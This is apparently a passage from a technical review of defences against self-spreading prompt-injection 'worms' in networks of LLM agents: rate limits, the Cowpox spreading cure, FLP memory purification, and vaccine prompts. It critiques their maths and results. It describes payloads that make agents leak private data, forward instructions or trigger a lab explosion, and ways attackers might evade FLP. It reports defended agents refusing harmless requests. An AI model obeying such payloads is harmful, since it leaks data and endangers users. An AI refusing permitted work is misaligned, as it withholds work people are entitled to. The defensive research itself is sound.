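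Throttling works because viral traffic looks different from normal traffic, which isn't necessarily true for agents. In *AgentWorm*, infected agents add the payload to replies they would have sent anyway, so a throttle would slow useful and harmful messages alike. It should work better against a payload that makes agents seek out new contacts.

Microsoft Research's *Red-teaming a network of agents* (2026) describes a payload of that kind on an internal platform with over 100 agents, running on GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and variants of GPT-5. The platform already had a 30-minute delay between posts and limits on tool use. A tester sent one agent a message that told it to reveal private data, choose another agent from the directory and forward the instructions. The message reached all six agents in the test group and kept circulating for more than 12 minutes. It spread too quickly for the 30-minute delay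 to have applied, so the delay evidently covered forum posts but not direct messages. The agents stopped only when they ran out of permitted actions, after more than 100 model calls at their owners' expense. A fixed budget of actions limits the total damage, but this one was too large to protect any of the six agents.

More data is available on how limits affect ordinary activity. Zerhoudi and colleagues studied Moltbook, a social network for AI agents. Owners choose the models their agents use, and few profiles name them. On January 31, 2026, the platform limited agents to 100 comments a day, with 20 seconds between comments. This had no visible effect on overall activity, though a later influx of new agents may have hidden one. On February 8, it limited agents in their first 24 hours to three posts, 20 comments and one new community. New agents' average first-day activity fell from 32.9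 to 4.0 actions, while posts barely changed, from 3.8 to 3.6.

Zerhoudi and colleagues attribute the 88% drop to the new limits, but their figures make this uncertain. Actions other than posting fell from about 29 to 0.4 per agent, far below the permitted 20 comments, while the average number of posts stayed above the supposed maximum of three. Agents across Moltbook also generally shifted from commenting to mass posting a few days later. The limits may have contributed to the drop, but comparing the periods before and after them can't show how much.

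It is also unclear how much useful work such limits prevent. *Behavioral Determinants of Deployed AI Agents in Social Networks* (2026) observed agents on Moltbook for a week and found that scheduled sessions kept running after agents had reached the platform's limits, but produced no visible output. The agents' owners were presumably paying for at least some of these sessions, but the study could not determine how many there were. No published experiment from 2025 or 2026 appears to have compared how a payload spreads with and without a limit on agents' messages, or measured how much such a limit delays their work.

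### Slowing an outbreak and stopping it

A rate limit can be useful even if R0 stays above 1, because it gives operators more time to respond. Suppose one of 40,000 Kimi agents is infected, a cycle lasts 30 minutes and operators clean 5% of infected agents per cycle. The infection then reaches 1,000 agents after about 3.3 hours with five contacts per cycle and after about 12 hours with one, according to the *AgentWorm* formula. If operators take no further action, the infection settles at about 95% of agents with five contacts per cycle and about 85% with one.

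The same limit can stop an outbreak if operators keep cleaning at the usual pace while the agents slow down. Suppose operators clean 10% of infected agents every half hour, and each agent still contacts five others per cycle. With a 30-minute cycle, R0 is 10.4 for Kimi agents. A four-hour cycle allows eight rounds of cleaning between contacts, and R0 falls to 1.3. At eight hours, it is 0.65 for Kimi and 0.98 for Minimax, so both outbreaks would die out, though agents would contact each other only a sixteenth as often. Without cleaning, a longer cycle only delays the infections.

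Moltbook sped up its agents' schedule on February 5, 2026, by instructing them to check in every 30 minutes instead of every four hours. In this example, such a change would multiply R0 by eight. Zerhoudi and colleagues found that the share of posts with at least one comment fell from 90% to 32% after the change, because posts increased faster than comments. A slower schedule may do little harm when agents' messages are mostly noise, but it would delay a team whose members need answers from one another to finish a job.

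## Cowpox: a cure that spreads from agent to agent

Wu and colleagues designed Cowpox to stop the adversarial image from spreading through the paired chats. It is named after a mild disease that protects people against smallpox once they have caught it.

A defender must control most of the population to clean agents or limit their contacts. Cowpox assumes that the defender controls only a few agents, because the rest may run on other people's phones or vehicles. The defender's agents produce a cure sample, which spreads through ordinary chats.

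### How a defended agent makes a cure

A defended agent chats like any other, but it also inspects its own answers. It inserts each answer into a prompt chosen at random from a pool and asks a language model whether the answer is harmful. Varying the prompt makes it harder for an attacker to design outputs that pass this check. If the model classifies the answer as harmful, the agent finds the image that led to it, builds a cure sample and puts the cure in the album in that image's place. When the agent next asks the questions, it can retrieve the cure and send it to its partner, who stores it like any other image.

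The cure works because a questioner bases its plan on its chat history. Once the history contains the attacker's sentence, the plan resembles that sentence. The defended agent adjusts the cure until the retrieval program scores it slightly higher than the payload for a plan like this. An infected agent that receives the cure therefore retrieves it instead of the payload, answers normally again and passes the cure on.

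Wu and colleagues followed one agent, a mouse named Mary, through this process. Mary caught the payload in round 3 and spread it in round 4. The infection lasted until round 25, when a partner sent Mary the cure, and Mary passed the cure on in round 26. The payload was still in Mary's album at that point, with a slightly lower score.

A cured agent can therefore still carry the payload. The album discards its oldest image first, so a payload that arrived before the cure will usually be removed before the cure is, unless another infected agent sends a new copy. The current infection rate counts only agents that behave harmfully, so it can fall to nearly zero while many albums still contain the payload.

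### Two ways to build the cure

The first method starts from the infected image, x, and looks for a small change φ that maximises

R(x + φ, μ′) + L(M(x + φ, q), μ′).

Here μ′ is the text that an infected agent would use to search its album, and R is the retrieval score for that text. M is the model's output for the image and a question q, and L measures how far this output is from the harmful one. The first term makes agents retrieve the cure, and the second makes the cure harmless.

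Wu and colleagues found that they could usually drop the second term, because raising the retrieval score alone made the image lose its harmful effect after enough optimisation steps. They suggest this resembles the way models forget old tasks when they learn new ones. But the shortened formula doesn't require the cure to be harmless, so a defender who uses it relies on optimisation removing the harm as a side effect.

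They tested the shortened method on 200 infected images and compared the model's answers to the cured and infected versions with its answers to the clean originals. On BLEU, a measure of shared wording that runs from 0 to 1, the cures scored 0.82 to 0.87 and the infected images at most 0.01. On a measure of similar meaning, the cures scored 0.88 to 0.91 and the infected images 0.58 to 0.62. The cures restored much of the pictures' original content, but a few can still trigger the harmful output without much effect on overall scores like these.

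The second method starts from a clean image that the defended agent has saved from earlier chats, and maximises

R(x + φ, μ′) + R(x + φ, C),

where x is now the clean image and C is its caption. The second term keeps the image easy to find when an agent wants to discuss its actual subject. The process stops once the cure scores at least as high as the payload for μ′. This method suits payloads that contain no useful picture, and it avoids starting from an image built to cause harm. However, the defended agent has to maintain a collection of clean images, and the cure restores nothing from the picture that the attacker altered.

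### When the cure displaces the payload

Once a cure is in circulation, the population has three groups: susceptible agents, infected agents and cured agents. Wu and colleagues describe what can happen in a chat with four probabilities:

- β is the chance that an infected questioner infects a susceptible answerer.
- δ is the chance that a cured questioner passes the cure to a susceptible answerer.
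- ε is the chance that a cured questioner cures an infected answerer.
- η is the chance that an infected questioner reinfects a cured answerer.

Let x now be the share of infected agents and y the share of cured agents, so that 1 − x − y are susceptible. To simplify the model, Wu and colleagues set δ equal to ε and ignore natural recovery. The version of the paper on Wu and colleagues' own site gives equations that can be written as

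dx/dt = ½[βx(1 − x − y) − (ε − η)xy]

dy/dt = ½[εy(1 − y) − ηxy].

The factor of ½ is the same as in the model without a cure. In the first equation, susceptible agents become infected at a rate set by β. Infected and cured agents also convert each other, and the net result depends on ε − η.

The proof that the cure wins uses the second equation. The share of cured agents grows whenever ε(1 − y) is greater than ηx. Infected and cured agents together can't exceed the whole population, so x is at most 1 − y. If ε is greater than η, it follows that

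ηx ≤ η(1 − y) < ε(1 − y)

for any y below 1. The cured share therefore keeps growing towards 100%, and the infected share falls to zero.

Wu and colleagues sometimes write the condition as ε ≥ η, but equality isn't enough. If ε = η, conversions in the two directions cancel out, so the infected share stays constant once the payload and the cure have divided the susceptible agents between them. If ε < η, the infected share never falls.

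The condition doesn't include the transmission rate β, so in this model even a payload that infects every susceptible agent it meets eventually disappears, although it may first reach nearly every agent.

The same inequality also limits how long the cure can take to spread, though the proof does not state this limit. The cured share grows at least as fast as a logistic curve with a rate of (ε − η)/2 per round. If one of 128 agents is cured at the start and ε exceeds η by 0.5, the cure reaches half the population in at most about 19 rounds. If the difference is only 0.05, the limit is about 194 rounds, three times as long as the main experiments.

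The equations also suggest that Cowpox gains little from a limit on contacts. If agents chat half as often, infections, cures and reinfections all slow by half, so the same share of agents becomes infected over twice the time. A limit would help mainly if building a cure takes long enough for the payload to spread in the meantime.

### What the proof assumes

The model describes only the period after a defended agent has encountered the payload and made a cure. Until then y stays zero, however large ε is. The model also leaves out the inspector, which has to recognise the harmful answer before the agent can make a cure.

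The guarantee also assumes that agents have an unlimited chat history, whereas the agents in these experiments remember only three exchanges. The cure has its advantage when an agent's history contains the attacker's sentence. With such a short history, a cured agent soon loses that sentence and may then retrieve the cure less often. When Wu and colleagues extended the history to five and seven exchanges, the peak of infection fell and the outbreak ended more completely, as this explanation predicts.

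The model also sets natural recovery γ to zero, so the payload never disappears by itself. This assumption is less cautious than it sounds, because albums discard cures as well as payloads. In tests with albums of five to 15 images, smaller albums produced a lower peak but a higher cumulative infection rate. Wu and colleagues explain that agents with small albums lose both the payload and the cure sooner, and those that lose the cure can be infected again.

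The following extension is not theirs, but it shows how much this can matter. Suppose agents lose the payload and the cure at the same rate γ, and δ can differ from ε. If δ is greater than 2γ, the cure alone settles at a share of 1 − 2γ/δ, and a reintroduced payload fades only if

½(ε − η)(1 − 2γ/δ) > γ(β/δ − 1).

With β = 0.9, δ = 0.3 and γ = 0.05, the cure protects two thirds of the agents, and ε has to exceed η by more than 0.3 to remove the payload. A cure with ε = 0.4 and η = 0.2 meets the published condition but doesn't remove the payload. If δ is below 2γ, the cure dies out once the payload is gone, and the population becomes susceptible again.

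Wu and colleagues also treat ε > η as equivalent to the cure having a higher average retrieval score than the payload. The two conditions differ because the retrieval program picks whichever image scores higher for a particular plan. If the cure scores 0.01 lower than the payload for nine plans and 0.2 higher for the tenth, its average is higher but it is retrieved for only one of the ten. A defender would have to measure how often the cure is retrieved.

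### Results with four defended agents

The main tests ran 128 LLaVA-1.5 agents for 64 rounds each, with the same chats and albums as in the original attack. Four of the agents, about 3%, were defended. The table shows infection rates for two payloads with altered borders and two with slight changes to every pixel. Where a cell has two figures, the first is for cures built from the infected image and the second is for cures built from a clean one.

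| Payload | Peak current infection, no defence | Peak current infection, Cowpox | Current infection at round 50, Cowpox | Cumulative infection at round 32, Cowpox |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Border, width 6 | 99% | 74% / 73% | 3% / 3% | 91% / 90% |
| Border, width 8 | 99% | 76% / 78% | 2% / 0% | 91% / 92% |
| All pixels, smaller change | 99% | 55% / 55% | 3% / 1% | 84% / 84% |
| All pixels, larger change | 100% | 69% / 71% | 2% / 3% | 90% / 91% |

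Without Cowpox, 94% to 99% of agents were still infected at round 50. Cowpox ended outbreaks that would otherwise have continued, but only after most agents had been infected. With the border of width 6, only 12 or 13 of the 128 agents had avoided infection by round 32. Cowpox is therefore useful against a payload that does more damage the longer it stays active, but offers much less protection against one that steals an agent's data the first time it runs.

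Wu and colleagues conclude that cures built from the infected image usually work better. The difference is small. With these cures, infection fell to 10% one or two rounds earlier, but peak infection was lower for only two of the four payloads.

Some of the figures for undefended agents are probably wrong. For two payloads, the figures are identical except for the peak, and both list 61% of agents as currently infected at round 16 even though only 44% had ever been infected. This makes the early rounds hard to compare, but it doesn't account for a fall from over 90% infected to 3% or less.

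Ma and colleagues, who developed a competing defence, also tested Cowpox and found a similar pattern with more variation. They started with four infected agents instead of one and used four small open models: LLaVA-1.5, InternVL2, InstructBLIP and Qwen2-VL. The share of agents infected at any one time peaked at 41% to 83%, and between 94.5% and 100% of agents became infected at some point. By round 24, the share still infected was down to 7% with LLaVA-1.5 but was 67% with Qwen2-VL. The infection figures for InternVL2 and InstructBLIP are identical, so at least one set is probably a copying error.

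Wu and colleagues also tried a mixed population, with two models and two retrieval programs assigned to agents at random. The payload spread less well there, but Cowpox remained almost as effective. Their explanation is that the cure only has to influence retrieval, while the payload must also make each model produce the harmful sentence.

### How many agents need to be defended

As the number of defended agents rose from one to 16, the peak fell from about 100% to nearly 40% and came earlier. The cure starts as a single copy when the payload reaches the first defended agent, so having more defended agents gives the payload less of a head start. If the payload reaches N agents in random order and k of them are defended, the first defended agent is on average number (N + 1)/(k + 1) in the sequence. Among 128 agents, that is about the 65th with one defended agent, the 26th with four and the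 8th with 16.

In a large population with k defended agents, the payload therefore reaches about 1/(k + 1) of the population before it meets a defended agent, whatever the population's size. With four defended agents, that is a fifth, or some 200,000 agents out of a million. When Wu and colleagues raised the population from 128 to 512 and kept four defended agents, the peak was higher and came later. The cure starts from one copy in both cases, and one copy is a smaller share of the larger population.

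Starting with up to 16 infected agents made the outbreak begin earlier but hardly changed its peak. This agrees with the calculation, in which the payload's head start depends on the share of agents it reaches before it reaches a defended one. Wu and colleagues expect that starting with even more infected agents would eventually raise the peak.

### What happens when the inspector is wrong

The inspector was also LLaVA-1.5, and it judged a mixture of harmful texts and ordinary chat. When it examined one turn at a time, its accuracy was 84.7%, with a reported 2.8% false positives and 12.5% false negatives. These figures add up to 100%, so the error figures appear to be shares of all cases, whereas false positive and false negative rates are usually shares of the harmless and harmful cases respectively. If half of the texts were harmful, the inspector missed a quarter of them.

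Checking three turns and raising an alarm if any looked harmful increased accuracy to 89.1%. False negatives fell to 3.0%, but false positives rose to 7.9%.

Wu and colleagues argue that missed detections matter little because a defended agent usually meets the payload several times. But these inspections aren't independent attempts. The payload makes agents repeat the same sentence, so an inspector that misses it once may well miss it again, although the varied prompts should help. The harmful texts in the test were also fairly obvious. A payload that makes agents recommend a certain product or share a file may be harder to detect, and there is no cure unless the inspector raises an alarm.

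False alarms cause a problem specific to this defence, because each one makes the defended agent release an image designed to spread. Four defended agents give about 128 answers in 64 rounds, so a false positive share of 2.8% means three or four unnecessary cures. Wu and colleagues consider this acceptable because so few agents are defended. In a population without any payload, Cowpox barely changed the scores GPT-4o gave agents' answers to a set of standard requests. During an attack, the scores dropped sharply and later recovered.

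### Does every payload have a cure?

Wu and colleagues argue that a cure is always easier to find than a payload. The defender looks for the image with the highest retrieval score. The attacker also wants a high score, but can only choose among images that make the model produce the harmful sentence. Dropping a constraint can raise the best attainable score or leave it unchanged, but can't lower it. They conclude that for any payload v, there is a cure c with

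R(c, μ′) ≥ R(v, μ′).

The inequality is correct but proves very little, because the payload itself satisfies it. A useful cure must score higher than the payload and must not trigger the harmful sentence, but the argument leaves out the second requirement. With that requirement included, the defender searches among harmless images and the attacker among harmful ones. Neither group contains the other, so the argument no longer shows which side can reach the higher score. If the highest-scoring image overall is harmful, no cure can score higher than it.

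The practical evidence for the claim is stronger than the proof. Harmful images seem to be rare and fragile, since raising an image's retrieval score was usually enough to remove its harmful effect. The defender also doesn't need to disguise the changes, while an attacker who wants the payload to look ordinary can alter the image only slightly.

An attacker can respond to a cure by modifying it. Wu and colleagues tested this in a run of 128 rounds with four defended agents and cures built from clean images. Their attacker obtained a cure from the first outbreak, altered it until it scored higher than the original and triggered the harmful sentence again, and released it in round 65. A second outbreak followed but peaked much lower than the first. They suggest this was because some agents were already immune and the cure's high score left the attacker less room for improvement.

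The test covers only one response, by an attacker who started from the defender's cure. An attacker who expects Cowpox could instead push the first payload's retrieval score as high as possible, leaving less room for a cure to score higher, or aim for outputs that the inspector accepts. Ma and colleagues argue that attackers can get around the defence by training payloads that agents retrieve more readily, but the smaller second outbreak suggests that this is harder than they imply. Retrieval scores in these chats have a fixed maximum, so the two sides can't keep outscoring each other indefinitely, and it isn't known which would be ahead when the scores stop rising.

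### What the cure costs

A successful cure takes over the albums much as the payload did. Wu and colleagues report that defended agents tend to select only one or two cures, so conversations may become monotonous as these spread. They propose temporarily switching off retrieval and making defended agents send out cures based on different pictures. Ma and colleagues' main objection to Cowpox is this loss of variety. The GPT-4o scores don't rule out the problem, because an agent can answer standard requests well and still bring up the same picture in every chat.

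Agents also lose information because copies of the payload and the cure displace other images. Curing an agent doesn't restore the lost images. The only safeguard Wu and colleagues offer is to have defended agents back up data during normal chats, but these backups can't restore what other agents stored.

Wu and colleagues tested Cowpox only in these paired chats, but they expect it to work in many situations where the attack does, because both work by competing to be retrieved from an agent's memory. Many agents also have memory that doesn't depend on such competition. For example, a payload in one of OpenClaw's main configuration files would reach the model whether or not a cure was stored beside it.

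## Foresight-Guided Local Purification: removing the payload inside each agent

Ma and colleagues object that Cowpox only swaps one image that agents keep choosing for another. In May 2026 they proposed Foresight-Guided Local Purification (FLP), in which every agent tests its own memory and deletes the payload. FLP adds nothing that spreads between agents, so their conversations should stay as varied as before. They tested it in the paired chats, mainly on LLaVA-1.5 but also on three other small open models, all far weaker than current ones.

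### What a spreading cure does to variety

The objection rests on retrieval entropy, which measures how varied the retrieved images are. If agents retrieve image j with probability P_j, the entropy is

E = −Σ P_j ln P_j.

For ten equally likely images, each term is 0.1 × ln 10, and the ten terms add up to an entropy of ln 10, or about 2.30. If agents always choose the same image, its probability is 1, and the entropy is 0 because ln 1 = 0.

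Under Cowpox, the population's entropy can't exceed the average entropy of its clean, infected and cured groups, weighted by size, plus a term for how evenly the agents are divided among them. As the cure spreads to nearly every agent, this term approaches zero and only the cured agents' own entropy remains. Ma and colleagues take that to be about zero because they assume cured agents always retrieve the same cure. Entropy falls sharply even before every agent is cured. If 90% of agents retrieve one cure and the rest choose evenly among ten other images, the entropy is about 0.55, less than a quarter of its original value.

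The bound is correct, but the near-zero entropy of cured agents is an assumption. Several cures can circulate at once because each defended agent builds its own, and a cure has an advantage mainly when an agent's plan resembles the attacker's sentence. In tests with eight payloads on LLaVA-1.5, total retrieval entropy over 64 rounds under Cowpox was 41% to 60% of that in a clean population, compared with 27% to 29% without a defence.

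Part of the loss under Cowpox comes from the early rounds, when the payload dominated. Judging roughly from the published totals for rounds 32 and 64, Cowpox populations had about 30% to 63% of the clean population's entropy in the second half, assuming the clean population's entropy stayed steady. The cure therefore seems to reduce variety considerably, but these populations didn't approach the total collapse that the argument implies.

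### How an agent checks itself

Before an agent talks to other agents, FLP makes it simulate conversations with itself, without sending any messages out. The software picks four personas at random, each with its own name, gender and personality, and pairs them up. In each pair, one persona writes a plan, retrieves an image from the agent's real album and asks a question about it, and the other persona answers.

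Different personas in a clean agent should choose different pictures and discuss them differently, but in an infected agent the payload makes both the pictures and the wording repetitive. FLP therefore calculates the retrieval entropy of the practice chats and their semantic diversity, which is 1 minus the average similarity in meaning between them. It flags the agent only if both values are at or below thresholds taken from clean populations.

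Four personas make only two practice chats, and the published formula counts one image from each. The entropy is therefore 0 if the images match and ln 2 if they differ, so this part of the check only tests whether both chats used the same image. If a clean album has ten images that are equally likely to be chosen, the two chats will use the same one 10% of the time by chance. When Ma and colleagues used retrieval entropy alone, the check wrongly flagged 12.3% of clean agents, which is close to this estimate.

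The check works only with several different personas. With two personas, it flagged 7.5% of both infected and clean agents, which is no better than flagging agents at random. With one persona, it flagged 25.4% of infected agents and 26.4% of clean ones.

### Finding the payload by repeated halving

A flag shows that an agent is probably infected but doesn't identify the image responsible. FLP first compares the average meaning of the practice chats with the previous round's average. A sudden change suggests that the payload has just arrived, so FLP deletes the newest image and the newest chat record.

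If there was no sudden change, the payload is probably older, so FLP searches the album. It splits the album in half and runs the practice chats on each half. It stops searching any half that passes and keeps splitting any half that fails. Once a failing group contains three images or fewer, FLP deletes the whole group.

With a single payload, only one half should fail at each step, which halves the number of suspect images. An album of m images needs about log₂(m/3) halvings before three or fewer are left. Ten images need two halvings and 1,000 need nine, and doubling the album adds only one more. Each halving requires two tests, so searching 1,000 images takes about 18 tests, compared with 1,000 if every image is checked separately. An album with several payloads takes longer because the search may have to follow several branches.

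Ma and colleagues tested the removal step on 1,000 agents, of which 40% had two payloads in their albums, 40% had one and 20% had none. FLP removed 97.7% of the payloads and kept 80.6% of the harmless images. Deleting the newer half of each album removed only 51.7% of the payloads.

Almost all the loss of harmless images comes from deleting in groups. In a ten-image album, the final groups contain two or three images, so some harmless ones are deleted along with each payload. If the payloads are at random positions and every test is correct, this procedure should keep about 80.4% of harmless images, close to the measured figure. Testing the last few images one by one would save more of them, but small groups are harder to judge. With only two pictures available, two practice chats will use the same one half the time.

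### How often the check is wrong

In a separate test with 800 agents, the check found 88% to 100% of infected agents, depending on the payload, and wrongly flagged 5.7% to 7.1% of clean ones. For a payload with an altered border of width 6, the false-positive rate was 6.7%, and 86% of the flagged agents were infected.

Ma and colleagues state that 70% of these agents carried a payload, but their figures fit only a population with 30% infected. At 70%, the same error rates would give a precision of about 97%. Precision falls further when infection drops below 30%. If four of 128 agents were infected, the check would flag about four infected agents and eight clean ones, so only a third of the flags would be right. If the false-positive rate stayed at 6.7%, a clean agent would receive about four false alarms in 64 rounds. A false alarm does little harm if the halving search then finds nothing,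 but the quick method deletes the newest image without a second test.

Recall, the share of infected agents that the check finds, also varies between runs. It is 90.8% in one comparison and 95.4% in another, under what appears to be the same set-up. In the test of the separate components, semantic diversity alone found 91.3% of infected agents, and requiring low retrieval entropy as well supposedly raised this to 95.4%. An extra condition can't increase the number of agents flagged if the thresholds and the agents' responses are the same, so at least one of these must have changed.

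### The comparison with Cowpox

The main comparison used 128 LLaVA-1.5 agents over 64 rounds, with four border payloads and four that altered every pixel. Under FLP, the cumulative infection rate was at most 5.47%, or seven agents, and no more than four were infected at once. The cumulative rate was 0% for five of the eight payloads, because FLP had cleaned the planted agents before the first chat. Under Cowpox, in most settings every agent became infected at some point, and the lowest cumulative rate was 94.5%.

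These Cowpox results are worse than those Wu and colleagues published, where cumulative infection stayed below 95% for all 64 rounds. One possible reason is that Ma and colleagues started with four infected agents. Wu and colleagues probably started with one, since they describe an attacker with a single compromised agent, but they don't give a starting number for their main table. Infection in these chats can grow by at most half per round, so starting with four agents puts the payload at least three rounds ahead.

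That lead probably explains only a small part of the difference, because Wu and colleagues found that starting with up to 16 infected agents hardly changed the peak. The number of defended agents matters much more, and Ma and colleagues don't report how many agents they defended with Cowpox. FLP also had a large advantage in coverage in their comparison, since it ran on all 128 agents, including the four that the attacker had infected.

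Even when 32 of the 128 agents were infected at the start, infection under FLP rose only briefly and fell to zero within two or three rounds. Larger albums produced a similar short rise, which Ma and colleagues attribute to less precise searches.

The next table compares four models under the same payload. Retained entropy is the total retrieval entropy over 64 rounds as a share of the total in a clean population.

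| Model | Cumulative infection, Cowpox | Cumulative infection, FLP | Retained entropy, no defence | Retained entropy, Cowpox | Retained entropy, FLP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 | 94.5% | 0% | 27% | 42% | 100% |
| InternVL2 | 100% | 0% | 14% | 18% | 54% |
| InstructBLIP | 100% | 0% | 64% | 61% | 100% |
| Qwen2-VL | 100% | 0% | 33% | 34% | 96% |

FLP preserved far more variety than Cowpox on every model, but the InternVL2 result contradicts the claim that FLP restores a population to its original state. No InternVL2 agent became infected, yet the population lost almost half of its retrieval entropy. Ma and colleagues cite the other three models as evidence that FLP preserves variety and don't discuss InternVL2. FLP may have deleted harmless images after false alarms, or the two runs may have differed by chance. The values of exactly 100% are also suspicious, since two separate runs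 would rarely match exactly. The software probably caps the ratio.

FLP's advantage is smaller on measures based on wording. On LLaVA-1.5, the average meaning of the chats stayed closer to that of a clean population under FLP (a distance of 0.10 to 0.12) than under Cowpox (0.16 to 0.40). But the chats were about equally spread out in meaning under both defences, scoring 0.55 to 0.56 for FLP and 0.47 to 0.58 for Cowpox, compared with 0.51 for the clean population. Cowpox seems to have changed what the agents talked about without making their chats much more alike. Some of these figures may be copying errors, since the rows for border widths 6 and 12 are identical for all three methods even though the infection rates differ.

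### Does the proof show that the payload disappears?

Ma and colleagues state as a proposition that FLP reduces infection to zero and returns retrieval entropy to its clean level. Their proof assumes that FLP halts transmission and cleans infected agents. Infection must disappear under those assumptions, but the proof doesn't establish that FLP meets them.

The equations also describe recovery incorrectly. In the general formula, every change of state requires two agents in different states to meet. This makes sense for a cure that passes between agents, but an agent running FLP cleans itself. Taken literally, the formula implies that a fully infected population could never recover, because no clean agents would be left to meet.

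The measured error rates support the conclusion better than the proof does. Gu and colleagues showed that an outbreak fades if β ≤ 2γ, so a recovery rate (γ) of 0.5 is enough even if the payload always spreads (β = 1). In the tests, FLP found at least 88% of infected agents and removed 97.7% of payloads. If each check is independent, that gives a recovery rate of about 0.86 per round, well above 0.5.

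The outcome could be different if FLP keeps missing the same agents. With ten-image albums, a carrier that is never caught can infect up to ten others before the payload drops out of its album. If 11.6% of carriers, the share missed at the lowest measured recall, always escape detection, each of them produces an average of 1.16 new carriers that also escape, and the outbreak continues. For the payloads that FLP detected at least 99% of the time, the average would be 0.1 or less. Ma and colleagues don't report whether FLP tends to miss the same agents repeatedly.

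The claim about entropy also requires that cleaning leave the harmless images alone, but FLP deleted about a fifth of them in the removal test. Albums fill up again as agents chat, though the deleted images may not return.

### Attackers who adapt

Ma and colleagues did not test FLP against an attacker who knows about it. They argue that such an attack would be difficult because a payload has to produce the same behaviour reliably to spread, and FLP looks for that repetition. The argument is reasonable for the payloads they tested, which made every agent produce one fixed sentence.

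However, FLP flags an agent only if both the images and the wording lack variety, so an attacker has to defeat just one of the two tests. A payload could be retrieved every time and still go undetected if it made agents express the harmful message in different ways. Text payloads already vary like this without any effort by the attacker, as when the DeepSeek-V4-Pro assistants reworded their instructions.

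An attacker could also make the payload less dominant. Suppose agents with ten-image albums retrieve it in only 30% of chats. Without a defence, R0 is still 3. But both practice chats would retrieve the payload only 9% of the time, while a clean album produces a matching pair about 10% of the time. To bring R0 down to 1, FLP would have to remove the payload from roughly 9% of its carriers per round, which leaves almost no margin for mistakes in the search. The outbreak would be much slower, however, since a payload retrieved in every chat has an R0 of 10.

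FLP also searches only the image album, although the quick deletion removes the newest chat record as well. Ma and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't tested FLP on text-only agents or other kinds of work. *SAIGuard* (2026) describes a related defence for agents that work in teams. It simulates how an incoming message would affect communication over several steps and intervenes before an agent acts on the message.

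### Computing cost and control over the agents

Ma and colleagues report that FLP takes 2.0 times as long with four personas as with one. It takes 3.1 times as long with six and 4.0 times as long with eight, but recall rises above 99%. These figures don't measure how much slower FLP is than running agents with no defence.

Counting model calls gives an estimate of how much computation FLP adds. A real chat between two agents takes three calls, for the plan, the question and the answer, or 1.5 per agent per round. Each check runs two practice chats, which take six calls. If every agent runs one check per round, the total rises from 1.5 to 7.5 calls per agent, five times as many, not counting album searches. Ma and colleagues suggest running the checks while agents are idle, which would hide the delay, but FLP can stop a payload from spreading only if the check finishes before the agent's next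 chat.

FLP doesn't require the defender to train anything or look inside the models, but it has to read and edit the album and chat history of every agent it protects. Cowpox requires full access to models and retrieval programs, but only for the defender's own agents, which can be as few as four out of 128.

If FLP runs on only some of the agents, it works much like a vaccine, because protected agents stop passing on the payload but do nothing to clean the others. With an R0 of 10, more than 90% of agents would have to run it for the outbreak to fade, even if it never made a mistake. Such coverage is practical for a company that operates all of its agents, but hardly for an open network whose agents belong to many owners.

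Even if every honest agent runs the check, the attacker's own agent can skip it. That agent would ask the questions in about 32 of 64 rounds, and each partner could produce the harmful sentence in that same chat, before its next check. If the payload always worked, about 28 of the other 127 agents would give a harmful answer at least once, even if FLP cleaned each one immediately afterwards. The 0% results therefore apply only when the attacker plants the payload in an agent that the defender still controls.

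## Vaccinating agents with false memories and warnings

A vaccine is a short text that an agent receives before an attack, so it needs no extra model calls, unlike checking the agent's memory before every chat, which takes several. Two studies have tested vaccines against payloads that spread through ordinary messages. One used false memories as the vaccine, and the other used a written warning.

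### False memories in a simulated laboratory

In *Multi-Agent Security Tax*, Peigné, Kniejski and colleagues (2025) simulated a chemistry laboratory run by seven agents. Atlas managed the project, Deng operated a robot that mixed chemicals, and the other five had jobs such as reviewing literature or analysing data. After the team had processed two messages, one of those five received a malicious instruction to start a reaction that would blow up the laboratory and to tell its colleagues to help. The attack came in 12 versions, and agents usually reworded it when they passed it on.

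In each defended run, all seven agents had the same one of four defences:

- The passive vaccine is a false memory in which the agent receives a malicious order and ignores it.
- The active vaccine is a false memory in which the agent also warns a colleague.
- The passive instruction, in the system prompt, tells the agent to watch for jailbreaks, which are messages designed to get around a model's safety rules.
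- The active instruction also tells the agent to alert other agents.

The false memory came first in the agent's history. None of these texts mentioned an explosion. In one false memory, someone orders the agent to flood the laboratory to test its drains, and in another, someone orders it to ship the microscopes to an outside address.

Peigné and colleagues used a separate test to measure agents' willingness to collaborate. They took 30 agents from undefended runs, each with a history of seven messages, added a defence and gave each agent six unusual but harmless requests. They used GPT-4o to judge whether the agent complied. In the table, the first figure in each cell is the share of 36 laboratory runs that ended without an explosion, and the second is the share of harmless requests that agents accepted.

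| Model | No defence | Passive instruction | Active instruction | Passive vaccine | Active vaccine |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 86% / 92% | 72% / 80% | 67% / 88% | 94% / 97% | 81% / 96% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 86% / 64% | 100% / 29% | 100% / 43% | 94% / 64% | 92% / 63% |
| GPT-4o (May 2024) | 81% / 98% | 94% / 68% | 92% / 74% | 78% / 97% | 97% / 97% |
| GPT-4o (August 2024) | 81% / 92% | 100% / 26% | 100% / 17% | 100% / 92% | 94% / 92% |
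| GPT-4o mini | 50% / 92% | 69% / 64% | 81% / 78% | 50% / 91% | 86% / 91% |
| Average | 77% / 87% | 87% / 52% | 88% / 61% | 83% / 88% | 90% / 88% |

The instructions made agents much less cooperative, while the vaccines had almost no effect on cooperation. With the August version of GPT-4o, both instructions prevented every explosion, but agents refused most of the harmless requests. The passive vaccine also prevented every explosion with this model, and agents accepted as many requests as before.

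The active vaccine had the best average, but it beat the active instruction by only four runs out of 180. Of the 24 explosions it prevented, 13 were in runs with GPT-4o mini, the most vulnerable model. The passive vaccine didn't help GPT-4o mini at all. With GPT-3.5 Turbo, there were more explosions under either instruction than with no defence, although 36 runs are too few to rule out chance. All five models are now old, and newer ones may respond differently.

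These figures show how often the attack succeeded, not how far it spread or how many agents each vaccine protected. An explosion happens only if an agent executes dangerous code on the robot, so a run can end safely even if most of the team is infected. Peigné and colleagues also had GPT-4o rate how each agent responded to the attack, but they present the results mostly as graphs. They give a number only for the largest reduction, 2.8 fewer messages from infected agents, for GPT-4 Turbo with the passive instruction.

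The collaboration test is also narrow. Many of the harmless requests sounded dangerous, such as one to determine the lethal dose of pharmaceutical waste in drinking water. An agent told to watch for attacks has some reason to refuse them, so the instructions might do less damage to ordinary work than the table suggests.

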